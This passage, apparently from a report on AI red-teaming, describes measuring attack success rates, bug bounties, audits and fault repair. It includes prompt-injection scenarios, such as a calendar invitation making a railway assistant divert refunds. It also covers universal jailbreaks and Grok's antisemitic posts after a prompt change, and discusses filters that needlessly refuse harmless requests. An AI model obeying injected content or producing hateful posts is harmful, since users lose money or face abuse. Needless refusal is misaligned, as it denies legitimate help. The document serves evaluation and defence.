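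Attackers who learn from their failures, on the other hand, succeed more often than the formula predicts. If the chance of success starts at 1 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, an attacker who tries 100 times will succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The formula therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk, and a team that wants to know the risk over 100 attempts has to make 100 attempts. OpenAI does something similar in one of its jailbreak tests of Astra. The attacker adjusts its approach over several messages, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts.

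The setting in which a model is attacked can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 per cent. A company that looked only at the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model control a desktop.

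Attack success rates may also have different denominators. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of its test environments for browser agents, and reported that 1.4 per cent of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded when its newest safeguards were in place. This is a share of all attacks, so it can't be compared with Gray Swan's 63 per cent, which counts any success within 100 attempts. Anthropic's figures are more useful for judging its safeguards. Without safeguards, 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded, and the older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6 per cent.

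### Severity and needless refusals

An attack success rate counts a rude answer and a stolen payment equally. To take account of severity, a team can multiply the success rate of each kind of attack by the harm it does and add the results. Suppose that attackers get the railway assistant to be rude in 5 per cent of attempts, which costs the company €1 each time, and to pay a false refund of €200 in 0.1 per cent. The expected loss per attempt is

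0.05 × 1 + 0.001 × 200 = €0.25.

A new version is rude in 1 per cent of attempts and pays a false refund in 0.3 per cent:

0.01 × 1 + 0.003 × 200 = €0.61.

The total success rate has fallen from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent, yet the expected loss has more than doubled. Some harms cannot sensibly be assigned a value, so for the recipe assistant it would be better to set a separate limit for answers that could cause a severe allergic reaction than to average them with answers that result in bland soup.

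A developer can also lower the attack success rate by making the product refuse more, which OpenAI rightly doesn't count as useful robustness. Suppose the recipe company blocks every dish with an ingredient that its checker can't identify. Failures fall from 126 to 30 in 1,200 responses. But the assistant now refuses 60 out of 200 harmless requests, up from 14, including one for butternut squash soup from someone allergic to nuts. Some of those users will turn to a website that doesn't check for allergies, so the stricter filter may not make them safer.

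Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a small rise in the rate of needless refusals can affect far more requests than the attacks it stops. Suppose 100 of the railway assistant's million monthly requests are attacks. A filter that stops 50 more of them but wrongly refuses an extra 1 per cent of harmless requests will turn away about 10,000 harmless requests, or 200 for each attack stopped. This may be worthwhile if each attack would expose thousands of bookings, but not if it would produce a rude poem about the company.

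In Anthropic's tests of cyber-related requests in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's own website improved those answers, so testing the model without them doesn't establish how the product behaves.

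Better training can lower both the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests and the rate of refusals of harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra does better than GPT-5.6 on both. A developer should therefore publish the two rates together, measured on the same version with the same filters.

### How to read developers' results

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed industry examples and research and found no clear agreement about what red-teaming means. They concluded that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Google's count of 350 exercises, given on its own, is open to this objection, but the exercises can still be useful. Google told the OECD that its standard evaluations, unlike red-teaming, focus mainly on known risks. Some of the most valuable results of red-teaming may therefore be new problems that no existing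 rate measures.

Developers publish rates for prompt injection, though unevenly. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 included results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, some broken down by number of attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for one kind of test. VentureBeat listed no published prompt injection evaluation for Google's Gemini 3 models.

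OpenAI has since published much more. In August 2026 it added results to the system card for GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of the direct attacks that GPT-Red generated, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. It failed on 3.77 per cent of attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. A month later, Astra's failure rate on this second kind of attack was 0.21 per cent. If attempts were independent, the lower rate would reduce an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts from 98 to 19 per cent.

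The low figures may not hold against a new attacker, because OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An average can also hide attacks that succeed more often. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct attacks that succeeded over 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says only that the rate is below 10 per cent, which could be far above the average of 0.05 per cent.

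The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a weakness in up to 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios, and attackers can also look for different ones. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

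Another assistant withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. Willison (2026) accepts that training has made prompt injection much harder, but points out that these failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. He still advises against releasing any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

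## Testing by outsiders

Most published figures on attacks come from developers who tested their own products with attacks they chose. Outsiders may try methods that the developer's staff haven't thought of, and they have less reason to play down an embarrassing result. But the developer often decides who may test, what they may attack and what they may publish, so outside tests vary widely in how independent they are.

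### Six forms of outside testing

In an open bug bounty, anyone may look for faults and claim a reward. In an invited bounty, the developer selects the participants, often because the faults involve dangerous knowledge. A public contest sets fixed goals and usually runs for a limited time. Contracted testers are companies or research groups that work under an agreement with the developer. Government institutes also test by agreement, but at public expense. Auditors check the company's safety claims and working practices as well as its products. The table shows typical arrangements.

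| Form | Access | Who pays | Who chooses the scope | Who may publish | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open bug bounty | The public product | Developer | Developer | Tester, within the programme's rules | After |
| Invited bounty | The product, or a special copy of it | Developer | Developer | Developer; testers need its consent | Both |
| Public contest | Products or copies that the organiser provides | Sponsors | Organiser | Organiser | Both |
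| Contracted testers | Whatever the contract allows | Developer | Both sides | Depends on the contract | Mostly before |
| Government institute | Sometimes prototypes and internal rules | Taxpayers, with help from the developer | Both sides | Both, by agreement | Both |
| Independent audit | Confidential records and staff as well as systems | Usually the audited company | Auditor, following a standard | Auditor, often as a summary | At intervals |

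Contests can test several developers' products in the same way. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models and tried to complete 21 challenges, according to the organiser, Humane Intelligence. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger contest, which covered 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and over 60,000 of these, about 3 per cent, made an agent break its rules. This rate is a poor measure of the risk to a real product, because it depends on how often people repeated failed attacks. The comparison between agents is more useful, because participants pursued the same goals against all of them.

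### How a report travels

Suppose a tester finds that a calendar invitation can make the railway assistant send a traveller's refund to a stranger's account. She first checks whether the fault is in scope, meaning that the company accepts reports about this product and this kind of harm. The company's policy should also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Those rules would probably forbid her to touch other people's bookings, so she sends the invitation to herself and diverts a €2 refund from one of her own accounts to another.

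Her report includes the invitation, the full conversation, the time and place of the test, the model's version, and whether she used the website, the app or another company's product. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers said they need such details to fix a fault, but most of the reporting forms in that study have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

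The company's staff then try to reproduce the fault by sending the invitation 40 times, and it diverts the refund 22 times. They judge how serious the fault is from the average refund and the number of travellers who have connected a calendar. Engineers fix the fault, and the company pays the tester.

Finally, the tester and the company agree on when she may publish, perhaps 90 days after her report. Publishing at once could let thieves use the method before the repair is ready, but if she needed the company's permission, the company could leave the fault open for years. A company also needs to know early whether a tester has published or is about to, because that makes the repair more urgent. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found a question about this only in Google's and in that of CERT, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates such reports.

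### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reward

Google opened a separate bounty for AI faults in October 2025. It had already paid over $430,000 for such faults under older programmes, according to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). Rewards reach $30,000 and are highest for reports about Search, the Gemini apps and Workspace products such as Gmail (*Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Infosecurity Magazine). A single panel now judges reports of both security faults and abuse.

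Google paid $890,000 for reports of AI faults in 2025, including $390,000 through the new programme, according to heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. The $890,000 was about 5 per cent of Google's bounty payments that year. Google also held an invitation-only event in Tokyo that April, where participants filed more than 70 reports on AI products and earned over $400,000. Heise online calls 70 of these reports valid, but Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says only that participants filed them. Neither source gives how many faults Google repaired.

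OpenAI has separate programmes for different kinds of fault. Its Security Bug Bounty takes reports of ordinary vulnerabilities, such as a way to see data without permission. In March 2026, OpenAI added a public Safety Bug Bounty for harm that doesn't depend on a conventional security flaw (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks that take over a user's agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. Staff can move a report from one programme to the other.

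OpenAI keeps dangerous biological knowledge private when outsiders test its safeguards. It challenges them to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a range of requests. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five test questions with one prompt and without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants must state their experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

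Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live safeguards. An earlier round, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of safeguards that had not yet been released, so the same kind of bounty can work before and after release. Ordinary security reports go to a different programme, which replaced Anthropic's older disclosure channel in May 2026.

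Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme may say that they took part, but they may not describe any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. There is a good reason for some of this secrecy, since a method that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model. That is also a reason to tell the other company, but a tester who has signed the agreement can't do so without Anthropic's permission.

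Top rewards are also easy to misread when nobody claims them. An unclaimed $50,000 prize may mean that the safeguards are strong, or that only ten people spent an afternoon trying to break them. A developer that cites an unclaimed prize as evidence of strong safeguards should publish the number of participants and the hours they spent.

### Faults that don't behave like software bugs

These programmes grew out of ordinary computer security, where a fault usually appears every time someone follows the same steps. The same attack on a language model, however, may work only some of the time. OpenAI therefore accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least 50 per cent of the time.

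The rule saves staff from investigating flukes, but it's hard to apply near the limit. In the railway example, 22 successes in 40 runs are compatible with a true rate between 40 and 69 per cent. If the staff had made only ten runs, an attack with a true rate of 40 per cent would have had a 37 per cent chance of reaching the limit of five successes. With 100 runs, its chance of reaching the limit falls to about 3 per cent.

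More importantly, the rule excludes attacks that may be well worth a criminal's time. An invitation that works once in ten attempts would still divert about 1,000 refunds if the attacker sent it to 10,000 travellers. It would make more sense to set the limit by expected harm, so that attacks on payments qualify at a lower success rate than attacks that produce rude replies.

Some AI faults also have no single fix. An early version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguished a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature and needs protections. For example, an assistant that writes polite letters can write them for fraudsters, and removing that ability would make the product useless.

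Bug bounties often exclude harmful content. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, including those that only make a model rude or produce information easily found with a search engine. Google directs concerns about content to each product's feedback form. Kotsovinos and Flynn argue that the form records the context and model version that staff need to diagnose the problem, and that the remedy is long-term training of the whole model, not a patch. This is reasonable from an engineer's point of view, but a tester who has spent a month showing that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people with eating disorders has to use the same form as someone with a minor complaint, with no prospect of a reward.

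A fault may also affect several companies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that failures can transfer between models and systems, and Zou and colleagues found that successful attacks in their contest often worked on other agents too. Yet each company's bounty covers only its own products. If the tester of the railway assistant reports the calendar attack to the railway, the airline whose assistant runs on the same model may never hear of it.

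### One report that took two models offline

Security staff can rate ordinary software flaws on a widely used scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks. This gap had consequences in June 2026, when a single outside report led to the suspension of two of Anthropic's models.

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, its staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a narrower way past the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one.

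The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

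Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. If Anthropic's comparison is right, millions of people lost access over a fault that gave attackers almost nothing new. However, this account comes from the company whose product went offline, and it doesn't explain the government's reasons in detail.

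Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff may raise the level but not lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

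The first score therefore changes with time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but today any security scanner can detect it. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored 0 or close to it. This shows that the scale is useful, but also that the result depends on which other models the scorer tries, and the first scorer will usually be the developer. The scale also fits cyberattacks better than other harms. For example, if a chatbot encourages a desperate user to hurt himself, it hardly matters that weaker chatbots would do the same.

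### Government institutes and released products

Government institutes can get access that bounty hunters don't have. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's collaborations with two such institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI.

CAISI studied ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, before its release in July 2025 and then attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. At first the team thought OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities harmless. It then combined them with an attack on the model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day after CAISI reported them.

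This case is a good argument for testing the whole released system. A conventional security team might have stopped after judging the software flaws unusable, and a team that tested only the model would have missed them. OpenAI doesn't say how long the flaws had been live or whether anyone else had used them, so the quick repair shows only that it responded well once it knew about them.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI repaired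 the product, corrected how it enforced its rules, and retrained its classifiers.

OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts during these tests. That made testing faster, but the number of successful attacks therefore overstates what an ordinary attacker could do. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and developing it set off many warnings that would probably have gotten a real attacker banned before the jailbreak was finished.

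The institutes haven't disputed OpenAI's account. UK AISI welcomed its publication, and NIST, which speaks for CAISI, credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements. Neither statement gives independent figures. These agreements are voluntary, so the developer decides whether to give an institute access, and a company with more to hide could refuse or offer less.

### The case for a right to test

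Researchers who work outside these programmes risk breaking the developer's terms of service. To find out whether a chatbot will write hate speech, for example, they have to ask for it, which the terms usually forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or any chance to appeal. Some researchers chose milder subjects to avoid trouble, and others shared their results only with friends.

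The paper proposed two protections. A legal safe harbour would stop companies from suing people who test in good faith and follow a disclosure policy. A technical safe harbour would protect testers' accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from claiming protection, developers could let trusted universities or non-profit organisations decide which researchers qualify, or at least give suspended researchers a proper appeal. The evidence for the problem came from informal conversations among the 23 authors and their colleagues, so it shows that some people held back but not how many.

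Existing programmes address this only partly. A bounty protects testers who stay within its scope, which excludes much of the content that social scientists and campaigners want to study. Invited programmes also let the developer pick its own critics. According to the 2024 paper, there was a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved the chance of getting access.

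The FLARE-AI project examines how people report faults they find in AI systems. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and compared 12 reporting systems. Only three accept anonymous reports, and the forms have between 7 and 53 fields. The researchers found little evidence that developers tell competitors about faults their models may share, so a careful tester has to fill in a separate form for each developer.

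The proposed alternative is a single form for reporting flaws, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. Software turns the answers into a standard file, suggests recipients, and sends the report to those the tester selects from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. It keeps no copy. Reports that involve sexual images of children go through a separate process, because sending the evidence could be a crime. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design, and several organisations have promised to connect their systems. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

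*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* suggests a similar centre, where organisations would subscribe to reports by subject. Meta, for example, could receive every report labelled with one of its Llama models.

### Why developers hesitate

Wider sharing makes leaks more likely. If a tester sends details of an unrepaired fault to 30 organisations and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent. It would be safer to send the full method only to developers whose products are affected and give databases a short description until the repairs are ready.

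Protecting testers from suspension also creates a risk. UK AISI set off many warnings while developing its attacks, so account bans are a useful safeguard. Anyone exempt from them can practise undisturbed, including a criminal with a stolen university login. For the most dangerous subjects, it seems right to check people individually and give them a separate test copy, as Anthropic does. The argument for these precautions is much weaker for tests of political bias or bad medical advice, where an attacker would gain little from the exemption.

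False reports are now the most pressing practical problem. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that on 1 October 2026 Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027 because of a surge in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". In 2025, 62 of the 192 reports to that programme earned a reward. The suspension doesn't affect Google's AI bounty, but the tools used to write these submissions can also write plausible reports about chatbots.

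Suppose the railway company receives 1,000 reports a month, spends half an hour on each, and finds 20 real faults. It then spends 25 hours of reading for each real fault. It could cut this time by requiring every report to include a script that replays the attack on a test account. Software could run each script 20 times, and staff would read only the reports whose attacks worked at least once. This would filter out invented faults without closing the programme to newcomers, though it would not help with faults that take human judgement to recognise.

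### From testing products to auditing companies

A tester can find faults in a product but can't tell whether the company reads its alarms or lets its safety staff delay a release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that independent auditors check this at the companies with the most capable models. The auditors would verify each company's claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and industry standards. They would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would need to see confidential records and interview staff.

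Audits differ in how far they rely on the company's word, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor examines a particular system and depends heavily on information from the company. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information and assesses risks across the company. The auditor takes less on trust at level 3 and less still at level 4, where it could rule out any significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They acknowledge that nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

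A level 1 auditor of the railway's supplier might rerun the safety tests on one model and confirm the published scores. A level 2 auditor might also ask for every test result from the past year, including unpublished ones, and interview the engineers who decided to release despite a warning. Even then, the supplier could withhold a damaging file without the auditor knowing it existed.

An auditor who depends on a client's fees may hesitate to criticise that client. The paper calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of its many contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies or could sell audits, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as experience. Standards are also at an early stage. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which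 will turn international standards into assessment specifications, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Every voluntary arrangement is limited because the developer can refuse, and the law removes that option. How much the audits reveal will depend on the auditors' access and thoroughness.

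A yearly audit is also slow for products that change every week. An accurate audit of Claude Code in February 2026, for example, would have missed the changes that harmed it in March and April. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and findings to expire when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, return after a major release or incident, and use automated checks to monitor the live service.

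## Turning a finding into a tested fix

Audits, bounty reports and complaints help users only if someone fixes the faults they reveal. A language model's faults can come and go and appear in many different wordings, so a team can't easily tell whether a fix has worked.

### One fault from report to closure

Suppose the railway company raises its compensation rates, and on Monday at 10.00 an editor replaces the old policy with two documents, one on delayed trains and one on journeys with a change. The assistant's search now often returns only the first, so the assistant tells many travellers who missed a connection that they have no claim because their second train left on time. This is wrong because the company pays for the delay at the final destination.

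By 9.00 on Wednesday the company has 23 complaints about refused claims. An employee on triage duty, who sorts reports and decides which need work first, sees that 19 concern missed connections. She merges these into one record but keeps every original conversation, because the different wordings will be useful in tests. She keeps the other four separate because they come from travellers whose bank cards had expired. If she merged them too, the company would lose track of that problem when it closed the record.

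She then runs five of the conversations 20 times each, and the assistant gives the wrong answer in 60 of the 100 runs. If a fault appears in 5 per cent of runs, 20 attempts have a 36 per cent chance of missing it, so a record marked "could not reproduce" means little unless it gives the number of attempts.

She rates the severity by estimating how many people the fault affects and how badly. About 100 travellers a day ask about missed connections, so about 60 get a wrong answer. If half of them give up a claim worth €40, travellers lose €1,200 a day. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google staff, similarly judges safety by what a user might do, or fail to do, after reading an answer. Google also recommends considering whether a fault in a live product adds to an existing social disadvantage. This one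 might, because a deaf traveller can't easily phone the company to check.

At 11.00, before it knows the cause, the company starts passing all questions about missed connections to staff to contain the fault. This costs €4 per question, or €400 a day. Meanwhile, engineers rerun the 100 conversations with both documents inserted by hand and get no wrong answers. The model can apply the rule when it has the text, so the search component is at fault. If the answers had still been wrong, the engineers would have examined the model and the system prompt next.

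The team changes the search so that it fetches linked documents together. They first run their new test on the faulty version to confirm that it fails, since a test that passes there can't detect the fault. They then try 300 new questions in several languages on the repaired version. With no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. They also run the full regression set, because fetching more text could push something else out of the model's context.

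The engineers add thirty of the new questions to the regression set. They also add an exact test that runs whenever an editor changes a policy and checks that the search can find every rule. This test would catch the same mistake in the rules on bicycles or group tickets.

Finally, the company finds about 120 wrong answers in its logs from the 49 hours before containment. It sends the correct rule to the travellers who received them, replies to the people who complained, and publishes a short notice. Otherwise, travellers who had given up their claims would still lose their money.

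| Stage | Evidence needed before moving on | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | The conversation, time and product version for each report | 47 hours until someone noticed the pattern |
| Merge duplicates | Matching symptoms, with the original reports attached | 1 hour |
| Reproduce | Number of failures out of a stated number of runs | 30 minutes |
| Rate severity | People affected per day and harm to each | 15 minutes |
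| Contain | A check that the wrong answers have stopped | 15 minutes |
| Find the component | One change that makes the failure disappear | 4 hours |
| Repair | A reviewed change, linked to the record | 1 day |
| Retest and extend the regression set | The new test fails on the old version and passes on the new one, and nothing else gets worse | 1 day |
| Release in stages | No rise in errors among the first users | 3 days |
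| Tell users and close | A list of those affected, and two weeks without a recurrence | 2 weeks |

These times suit a fault that costs people money they can get back. If the assistant were revealing other customers' bookings, the company should switch off the feature within minutes of the first credible report, before trying to reproduce the fault.

### Choosing the repair

Google advises teams to balance "short-term simple fixes with longer-term learned solutions", where a learned solution is one that the model acquires through training. The usual options differ in more than speed:

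| Repair | Typical speed | Side effects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Minutes to a day | Removes the good parts of the update too | Good until the next release, which may bring the fault back |
| System prompt change | Hours | Can alter unrelated answers | Weak against habits from training, and a new model may respond differently |
| Blocklist or filter | Minutes to hours | Stops some harmless requests | Poor, since people reword their requests |
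| Retraining | Weeks or more | Can change any behaviour, so everything needs retesting | Best for faults in the model itself |
| Withdrawing a feature | Minutes | Users lose the feature | Complete while it lasts |

Rollback is usually the first choice when a new version has caused the fault and the old one was sound. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, after first making a quick change to the system prompt. But for the railway company, returning to last week's model would change nothing, because the fault is in the search, and restoring the old policy document would bring back the old compensation rates.

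Google's advice also needs adapting for products with many components. The lasting fix belongs in the component with the fault, which here is the search code. Retraining the model on the compensation rules would take weeks and have to be repeated the next time the rates changed. It still makes sense to pair a quick fix with a lasting one, provided somebody removes the quick fix afterwards. The railway company could set an expiry date for its handover to staff so that it doesn't become permanent by neglect.

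Engineers can be tempted to keep a quick fix because it often passes its own test. Suppose they had instead added this line to the system prompt: "If a traveller mentions a missed connection, say that they may claim." The five original conversations all contain the phrase "missed connection", so all 100 runs now succeed. But if only 30 per cent of affected travellers use that phrase, and the others write that the second train had already gone, the real failure rate has fallen only from 60 to 42 per cent. The other rules in the second document are also still missing.

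To catch this, someone who hasn't seen the repair should write the retest questions. The questions should vary in wording and language, and cover neighbouring rules that share the suspected cause.

### AI Overviews since May 2024

AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes above Google's search results. Google opened them to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within about two weeks, people on social media were sharing absurd answers, including a suggestion to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

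*AI Overviews*, Google's account of the episode, describes extensive tests before the launch: red-teaming, samples of typical queries, and a trial on a share of search traffic. These tests could easily miss a question such as "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had asked before. Almost the only page on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished, and the summary linked to it. Other bad answers came from jokes in discussion forums or from misread web pages. Google also found many faked screenshots of bad answers, which is another reason to reproduce a report before acting on it.

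Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and user-written content, and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of query where they had not helped. It also tightened the conditions for health queries. In its account, Google doesn't say how long any of the wrong answers stayed online. It reports content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced a summary, but the policy covers harmful or obscene content, so a summary can be wrong without violating it.

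The health changes did not prevent further problems. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that summaries about liver blood tests gave normal ranges without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with serious liver disease might be wrongly reassured. Google removed the summaries for two exact queries, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". But the Guardian still got a summary by typing "lft reference range", according to the Irish Examiner's reprint of its story, *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*. Several hours later, TechCrunch found that the reworded queries no longer produced summaries either. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) describes both checks.

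Google wrote in 2024 that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one, and told the Guardian in 2026 that it works on broad improvements. From outside, the first removal looked like a fix for individual queries. The later one could have been a broader repair or a longer blocklist. Google left up other summaries that the Guardian had criticised, on cancer and mental health, saying they linked to reputable sources.

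In a wider check, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), researchers sent Google 55,393 trending queries from a location in the United States in March and April 2026. They split the AI summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages it cited. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1 per cent of the claims. For another 7.0 per cent, the text the researchers retrieved didn't address the claim, in some cases perhaps because their software missed part of a page.

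They also found that the quality of a source had little to do with whether the summary represented it correctly. Several of the 2024 repairs kept poor sources out, which can prevent advice about glue but doesn't stop the model from misreading a good page. The study can't show whether accuracy has improved since 2024, because nobody made the same measurement then. It also tests whether a claim agrees with the cited page, so a claim that repeats the page's error would pass.

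### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on the social network X. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to code that feeds into Grok reactivated a set of old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

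In that statement, xAI says it observed undesired responses on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. That day, the company wrote that it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited X's millions of users with helping it find problems quickly (Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025)). The first signal therefore probably came from users.

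xAI's engineers looked for the cause by removing instructions and comparing the results, an ablation method that Anthropic later used on Claude Code. They identified three passages, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. With these instructions, Grok echoed whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. A test made up of isolated questions could have missed this because the fault depended partly on other people's posts.

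xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Within days it had to correct related faults in its new model, Grok 4. When someone asked for its surname, Grok searched the web, found the viral story about "MechaHitler" that the first fault had caused, and gave that name as the answer. Willison (2025) records that xAI added an instruction to the system prompt that Grok should not trust outside sources about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked". The addition suggests that the first wording was too narrow.

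Musk doubted that the system prompt was the right place for a fix. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes his post saying that he had spent several hours on the prompt, but "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model. He expected the next foundation model to be much better. In its statement, xAI instead blamed the instructions. Both explanations may be partly right, since instructions can bring out tendencies that a model learned in training.

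Grok had failed publicly before. In February 2025, users found that someone had changed its instructions to stop it from naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation, and in May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted (PolitiFact). xAI blamed the May fault on an unauthorised change to the system prompt and restored the previous version (The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*). It also promised to publish its prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team for incidents that its automated systems missed (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

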